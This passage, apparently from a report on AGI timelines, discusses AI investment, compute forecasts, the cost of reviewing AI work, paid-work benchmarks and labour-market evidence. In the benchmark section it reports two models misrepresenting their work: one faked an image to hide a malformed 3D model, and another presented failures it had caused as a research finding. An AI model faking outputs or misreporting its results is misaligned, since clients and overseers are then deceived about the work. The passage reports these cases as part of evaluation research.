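In the longer run, customers have to pay for all this. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how useful models bring in sales, which attract investors and help pay for research and more chips. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of its sales left after the direct cost of running its models, rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May 2026. At 70%, every $10 billion of sales leaves $7 billion for research, training and other costs.

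Wiblin estimates that the largest companies are investing about $600 billion in AI this year and will need about $600 billion of annual revenue to earn a good return. The revenue they need depends on how long they keep investing. If they built everything once and the chips lasted six years, $100 billion a year would cover the purchase price, but if they spend $600 billion every year, they need at least that much revenue every year. In July, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026.

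Some of the revenue comes from the investors themselves. The Decoder points out that large technology companies fund AI start-ups, which then spend the money on those companies' cloud services. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a start-up and gets it all back as sales, its revenue grows even though no outside customer has paid anything. Sales to outside customers are therefore better evidence that the investment can sustain itself.

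Shareholders have noticed the risk, but their doubts haven't slowed spending yet. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Gil Luria on investors' complaint that companies were using up all their cash. Alphabet and Meta have since begun to spend more cash than they bring in. Even so, expected spending for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has risen from $610 billion in their early plans to $745 billion.

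### If investment stopped growing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment if revenue disappoints, and that progress would then depend more on better methods. But finding better methods also takes computing power.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine the two effects. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve at a rate set by the computing power available for experiments. After a period of adjustment, this gives

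growth of time horizon = k (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here k measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. As in the earlier research equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, but λ now measures the return to more experiments rather than more researchers. If all three stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A drop from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as a halving, because compute then takes twelve months to double instead of six.

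Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The table applies the same rule to METR's newer results, which make the 2029 starting point look too late. It starts from METR's 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026, and assumes that research compute has been growing fourfold a year. The last row assumes that spending stops growing, so computing power increases only because chips improve, at the 1.3-fold a year given in *AI in 2030*.

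| Annual growth of compute | Horizon doubles every | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| Twofold | 7.2 months | June 2028 | August 2030 |
| 1.3-fold | 19 months | January 2031 | September 2036 |

So even a pause in spending growth could delay these milestones by several years. The pause would matter much less if AI systems could replace scarce experiments with better thinking. The model excludes this possibility by treating experiments as the only input to better methods. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against that assumption, because it attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tested their model on only two families of language models, and they don't consider the result decisive.

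### Whether anyone would build a general system

Companies could have the money for AGI and still prefer to build something else. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI would develop as a growing set of services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop others, so together they could eventually do any task, including AI research. Nobody would need to build a single agent with its own long-term goals. Drexler thought this would also be safer, because people can more easily test a service with a limited job and can stop using it when the job is done.

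His argument is more about what form advanced AI will take than when it will arrive. A set of services that could together do everything people can do would arguably meet the definition of AGI, even if no single program in the set did.

Others have argued that generality is simply bad business. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a forum post, gives four reasons:

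- Most companies use simple models where simple models will do.
- Each increase in a model's size brings a smaller improvement.
- A developer can write a complete set of tests for a program with three functions, but not for one that is supposed to do anything.
- A company may earn more by hiring people and buying technology that complements their skills.

The post also includes a good reply to its own second point. The best search engine may be a hundred times as profitable as the second best, so a small improvement can be worth a great deal to the company that makes it first.

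*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a 2022 essay prize, goes further. It predicts that AGI will be possible within five to ten years but bets that a thousand narrow networks would outperform it on any real business or military goal, given the same data and computing power. Narrow systems, it argues, would be quicker to train, cheaper to run and easier to check. The essay also claims that they wouldn't attempt a takeover, because a network with fixed connections can't remember which steps of a plan it has completed. That argument no longer holds, because agent software now records the steps and gives the record back to the model.

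In 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield suspected that artificially evolving human-level AI would take too much energy to be practical. That may well be true, but companies train their models instead of evolving them, and training takes far less computation than Cotra's evolution anchor.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the opposite case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A person has to act on a tool's advice, while an agent can act at once, which is decisive in a business like high-speed trading. An agent can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, so it should learn better than a tool that can't. Companies that insist on tools would therefore lose to companies that use agents. The argument is stronger for agency than for generality, since a trading agent can be very narrow.

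A general model has an economic advantage because many uses share the cost of training it. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and can do a thousand jobs, while a narrow model for each job costs $5 million. The narrow models would cost $5 billion in total. But suppose each use of a narrow model costs ten cents less than using the general one. A narrow model then pays for itself after 50 million uses. A bank that processes 100 million forms a year should buy one, while a law firm that checks 10,000 contracts a year should use the general model.

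Customers have behaved roughly this way. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from general models, and the same model may write a program for one customer and summarise a contract for another. Specialised systems still lead in fields such as weather forecasting and the prediction of protein structures, where the data are unusual and the task stays the same. Drexler was also partly right, because companies often sell a general model as a product for a particular job, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. But they built the general model first, and the claim that nobody would find one worth building was wrong.

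Rivalry pushes companies in the same direction. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, list profit and competition among the reasons that companies pursue AGI, and argue that if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would carry on. This explains why companies try to build AGI, but they may still not know how.

### When a capable system is worth using

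An AI that can do a job may still be too expensive to use for it, and the largest expense is often the person who checks its work. Suppose a company tries the AI repeatedly until a reviewer accepts the result. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the AI is worth using when

(compute cost + review cost) / success rate < human cost

The division is there because a system that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. In the table, a person would do the task for $400.

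| Compute per attempt | Review per attempt | Success rate | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | 50% | $140 |
| $20 | $250 | 50% | $540 |
| Free | $250 | 50% | $500 |
| $20 | $250 | 80% | $338 |

The AI saves the company $260 when review costs $50, but when review costs $250, the AI costs more than the person, even if computing is free. Better reliability helps. With $20 of compute and $250 of review, the AI breaks even at a success rate of 67.5%.

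Attempts are not really independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it every time. The company could instead try the AI once and give any failure to a person. With $50 of review, the average cost is then $20 + $50 + half of $400, or $270, so the saving is smaller. But the break-even point is the same, so the formula still gives the right one despite its assumption about retries.

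Mistakes that the reviewer misses can matter even more. If one in 20 accepted results contains an error that costs $5,000 to fix, that adds an average of $250 per task, raising the cost of the $140 task to $390. People make costly mistakes too, so a fair comparison would count only the difference in error costs.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A year at that rate would reduce the $20 of compute to $1.54, but the task with expensive review would still cost $503. The decline matters much more when computing is the main expense. If an AI did the task perfectly but used $10,000 of computing, its cost would drop below $400 in about 15 months. An AGI that was too expensive to run at first would probably become affordable soon.

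Compute is already a small part of the cost in programming. In Todd's example, an hour-long coding task costs $0.30 with Anthropic's tools and $30 with a human programmer. If the AI succeeds half the time and the reviewer also earns $30 an hour, the AI is worth using only if each review takes less than about 29 minutes. Automatic tests can make reviews much faster, which is one reason programmers adopted agents early. An architect who has to inspect every detail of a building plan gains much less from the same success rate.

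People are also still needed while the AI works. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene at least once. Somebody has to stay available for this, which adds to the cost of review even when the final result is good.

The cost of reaching a given score can keep falling while chips become more expensive, because newer models need less computing for the same task but customers ask them to do many more tasks. The rental price of an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by about half between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Wiblin, after a decade in which the price of computing had fallen about 30% a year. Todd suggests that if AI could fully replace remote workers, the price of computing might rise towards the wages it saves. When he wrote, an H100 rented for about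 $2 an hour, and he estimated that it could run about ten AI workers with GPT-5's abilities. If each could replace somebody earning $50 an hour, companies might bid the rent much higher. For some years after it arrives, AGI could therefore be too scarce to use for low-paid work.

### Profit as the definition of AGI

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its early investors were entitled to. The definition mattered because Microsoft's access to new OpenAI technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, and a vague definition would have let OpenAI end that access early.

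The companies revised the contract in October 2025 to require that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if AGI came first. According to Brockman, AGI was no longer a trigger in the contract by the time GPT-6 Astra launched.

A profit threshold suits a contract because accountants can measure profits, but it is a poor definition of AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising with an ordinary chatbot. It could also build AGI and earn very little if competitors had built it too and cut their prices. The definition in OpenAI's charter at least concerns what the system can do.

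Revenue is more useful as evidence of progress. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since customers rarely keep paying for something useless. Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, made a similar point in a 2025 discussion. They expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary tasks across the economy rather than brilliant research, because mathematicians and biologists earn only a tiny share of all wages. Growing revenue therefore impressed Erdil more than high scores in mathematics.

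By this measure, Erdil's forecasts were too slow. In late 2023 he thought the leading laboratories might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By the time of the discussion he expected it in 2028 or 2029, and by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July 2026. Erdil still put AI that could do any remote job about 30 years away, because he saw much slower progress in agency and common sense than in mathematics. The revenue is a good reason to shorten that estimate, but we can't tell from it by how much, because customers are paying for what AI can already do and their spending is little evidence about the tasks it can't do.

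### Money and missing ideas

If AGI needs a scientific idea that nobody has had, money can pay for the search but can't guarantee a discovery or determine when it happens. Goertzel's argument about funding avoids this problem only because he assumes that the main ideas already exist.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts computing power, investment and benchmark scores, but says that no one can predict from scaling when AI will match a skilled person at every cognitive task. Nobody knows how much more scaling AGI would take, or whether it also needs new methods. The report's example of a task that had shown little progress with scaling was proving a substantial new theorem without help. AI did this within about a year, so it can improve quickly even at tasks where progress has been slow. The ability to learn on the job might come next, or it might take a decade.

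Recent history also suggests that technical progress often comes before the money. Wiblin dates the current boom to late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents reliable enough for many programmers to delegate whole projects to them. Anthropic's revenue and the rent of old chips rose steeply afterwards. Earlier investment had paid for the computers and researchers behind that model, so neither money nor science deserves all the credit. But if the next models had failed to improve, the same investors might have invested much less.

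### Governments and safety decisions

A government can stop a product that is both possible and profitable. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

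These controls have so far delayed releases by weeks, which hardly matters to a forecast measured in years. They also applied to release, so a developer could have kept using the models for its own research. If a government treated AGI the same way, it might delay the public release without delaying the invention. Longer delays, however, could reduce revenue and leave developers less money to build the next model.

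Developers may also decide to slow down. Three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers intend. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, so a pause is possible. But a company that paused alone could lose customers and investors to its rivals, so many proposals for a slowdown involve all developers slowing down together.

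On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, to set the limits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity.

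Even if developers agreed on a better measure, such limits might not delay AGI, because they concern how far machines surpass people. They would have more effect on the step from AGI to superintelligence. A limit on training compute could delay both, and the expense of large runs would make it easier to enforce. Only a few companies can afford the chips, and a government can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

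## Evidence from paid work and the wider economy

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the most direct check is to give AI systems work that people normally do for pay. Several organisations have built tests like this since 2025. Economists have also examined payroll records and hiring figures, where large-scale automation should eventually appear.

### Tests built from paid tasks

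*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own test, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in April 2026, about 85% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

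These scores look close to the charter's standard, but GDPval tasks come with instructions and files and require a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Employees often have to find out what somebody wants before they can start.

AI has done much worse on freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on real freelance work. 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork supplied projects they had already completed, and the researchers kept 240, including animations, building plans and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. Three trained evaluators compare each AI product with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

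The best system at the launch in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, reached 15.8%, or about 38. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in eight months, and another rise of that size would bring the success rate to 58%. However, the testers had improved the software around the models and raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $150 for Fable 5, so better models account for only part of the gain.

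At that limit, the work isn't yet cheap either. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every attempt, each accepted project would cost about $950, excluding the cost of review, compared with an average freelance price of $633. A client who knew which projects suited the model could pay much less.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports two results that matter for other tests. First, an automated judge that had agreed with people about earlier models put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the problem, and AI systems are still bad at operating such programs. Second, the projects that took people longest were no harder for AI than the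 short ones, so METR's time horizons can't be extended to this kind of work.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and had one attempt without help. In an informal trial in February, AI had failed every task. In October the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all the work. In one experiment, Astra set a length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

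Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised professional outputs that "match industry standards".

| Test | Who set the tasks | Who judged the work | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
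| GDPval | Experienced professionals | Others in the same occupation | 47.6% matched or beat the expert | About 85%, April 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers, from completed projects | Trained evaluators, three per project | 2.5% acceptable | 15.8%, Fable 5 |
| Epoch AI's tasks | Epoch AI's staff | Epoch AI, by its standards for employees | No task passed, February 2026 | 65% of requirements in October; no model up to standard in November |

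Epoch AI's test is small, and its staff chose both the tasks and the standard. They also dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered is a sensible way to find out what remains difficult, but it makes the test understate how much of the work AI can do.

Scores on other tests depend just as much on the choice of tasks. The best model passed 45.9% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses professional work that a program can grade. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and trading, and no model scored more than 12%. These percentages don't measure the share of the economy that AI could automate.

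The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to clients, physical labour or results that take a long time to judge, so even a perfect score would leave a lot of work untested. Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, which he noted excludes most actual jobs. So the tests are good evidence that AI can do some paid work, and that the leading systems don't yet meet the charter's standard.

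### Hiring of young workers

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, payroll records should show it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month through the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups, using ratings of how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with employment in June 2026.

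They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

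This design can rule out a weak economy that hurt all young workers equally, because that would not create a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. It can also rule out a slump in the exposed industries, which should have affected older workers too. It can't rule out other causes that affect young people in exposed jobs. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that remote work is one such cause, because it weakens employers' incentive to hire beginners. The gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for remote work, but shrank when they controlled for education. It was also smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. The researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal.

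The 19% could also exaggerate the number of lost jobs. If a graduate who can't find work in software becomes a care assistant, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the same person widens the gap twice.

The evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. This comparison has the same weakness as the American one. Employers who are unsure what AI will do next year might also avoid permanent contracts, so a fall in permanent hiring doesn't show that AI has taken over the work.

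MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a more sceptical conclusion from Statistics Canada. Youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (November 2026). That suggests a common cause, such as a weak economy, though the general decline could hide a small effect of AI. Economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) say that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted it deeply.

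An experiment that gave AI to randomly chosen firms would be far better evidence than a comparison of firms that adopt AI with those that don't, because the firms keenest to adopt it may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would still suggest a system well short of AGI, because AGI should threaten experienced workers as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down, which beginners bring from their education, more easily than knowledge gained on the job. This fits the weakness that critics of language models stress most, which is that the models can't keep learning after training.

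### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect large economic effects to take decades, however quickly AI improves in the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, the adoption of those products, and diffusion, in which organisations and laws adapt to them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes.

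"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety concerns will slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes can do serious harm. One example is software that American hospitals bought to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's tests, but an independent study found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Organisations learn about such problems by using a product cautiously for a while, and they would still need to do this with a more capable model.

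Company surveys support part of the argument. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, two thirds were using generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those had seen productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall (Genre and Parpais, 2026). For 38%, the main obstacle was a lack of uses for it. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that also found less use at work than the industry's claims suggest.

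The usual reply is that AGI would be much easier to adopt than electricity. In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that skilled immigrants can join an economy at once, while new technologies take much longer, because immigrants can read the manuals, ask colleagues and work out what needs doing. An AI that could do any remote job would use the same email and software as everyone else, so an employer wouldn't need to redesign the office or train the staff to operate it. The AI could also do much of the work of adapting the business to AI.

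Some delays would remain, because a court may require a licensed lawyer, a hospital may need a person to hold responsible, and a bank may refuse to share its records. But an AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its own model for research, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily slow recursive self-improvement.

The reply seems right about AGI, but it also makes slow adoption more informative about today's models. A company doesn't have to reorganise its accounts department before hiring an accountant. If it has to do so before a model becomes useful, the model isn't yet a substitute for an accountant. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may therefore hold for the systems companies use now but not for one that could learn the job as a new employee does.

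### Driverless cars

People often use driverless cars as an example of slow diffusion, though much of the delay was in the technology. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,800-mile trip across America, while its passengers worked the pedals. Passengers had to steer the other 50 miles or so, far too many for a car with nobody at the wheel. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the public would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020.

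Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo calculates that in more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars drive, but the difference is large.

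Even so, a system that is much safer than people on average can still handle an unusual situation in a way that no sensible driver would. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix.

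Until about 2020, driverless taxis were rare mainly because they weren't reliable enough. Since then, Waymo has also needed permits, cars, depots and local testing for each new city. Half a million rides is still few compared with the 270 million or so trips a week that Uber arranged worldwide in late 2025. Office software can spread faster than cars because a company can copy it at once and a person can check a report before anyone relies on it. The long wait between an impressive demonstration and dependable performance is therefore a better warning for AGI forecasts than the slow expansion from city to city.

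Cost is a further obstacle for most other physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The projection leaves out the possibility that AI will make robots cheaper to design and build. Still, AGI could arrive decades later under a definition that includes physical work than under one limited to work done on computers.

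### Wages and output on the way to full automation

Economists disagree about what the approach to AGI would look like even if companies adopted every new ability immediately. Korinek and his fellow economist Donghyun Suh compare the possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They treat all work as small tasks ordered by complexity. People can do all of them, while machines start with the simplest and work upwards. The outcome depends largely on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be.

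If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it and can do everything people can. Wages then collapse, because nobody will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. If a machine does an hour of accounting for $2, an accountant who wants the job has to accept about $2. But output grows much faster. Today, extra machines become less useful when there are too few workers to go with them. Under full automation, machines don't need workers, so adding more doesn't make each one less useful. Suppose $1,000 of machines produces $500 of output a year, owners reinvest 30% of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines grows by $150 minus $50, or 10% a year, and so does output.

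If there is no maximum to how hard tasks can be, there are always harder ones that only people can do. Wages can then rise forever, provided that automation is slow enough for investment in machines to keep up. Suppose every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and machines go from doing half of them to three quarters. The same workers can now concentrate on half as many tasks, so output could double. But the machines would then have to do three quarters of twice as much work, or three times what they did before. If owners triple the number of machines, workers remain scarce and wages rise. If they only double it, there aren't enough machines to keep all the workers busy, and wages fall even though a quarter of the tasks still need people.

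These scenarios are not forecasts, and nobody knows whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Even in the scenario that ends in collapse, wages can rise for years beforehand, because machines make people more productive at the tasks they still do. Healthy wages in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about which scenario we are in.

### What weak effects imply about timing

Weak effects on employment are only slight evidence against AGI being near. One would expect them if AI still can't do most jobs, but also if it soon will, or if it already could and employers were slow to use it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years. She thinks effects as weak as today's would be 80% likely if it does arrive by then and 95% likely if it doesn't. Seeing such weak effects should lower her estimate to about 46%.

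They count much more heavily against the claim that companies are already using AGI throughout the economy. The tests of paid work are better evidence on whether AGI exists but hasn't spread, because a model can attempt a freelance project without anyone reorganising a company or changing a law. Even the best published result on the Remote Labor Index is a failure rate of about 84%, so slow adoption can't fully explain why AGI isn't in wide use.

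The failure rate on the same tests has fallen from 97.5% in October 2025, which is some evidence against a long wait. AI revenue has grown quickly while employment has barely changed, which suggests that customers are finding uses for AI that don't yet replace whole jobs. If AI began to learn on the job, hiring of experienced workers should weaken first in firms that already use it heavily, and national employment figures might not show the change until much later.
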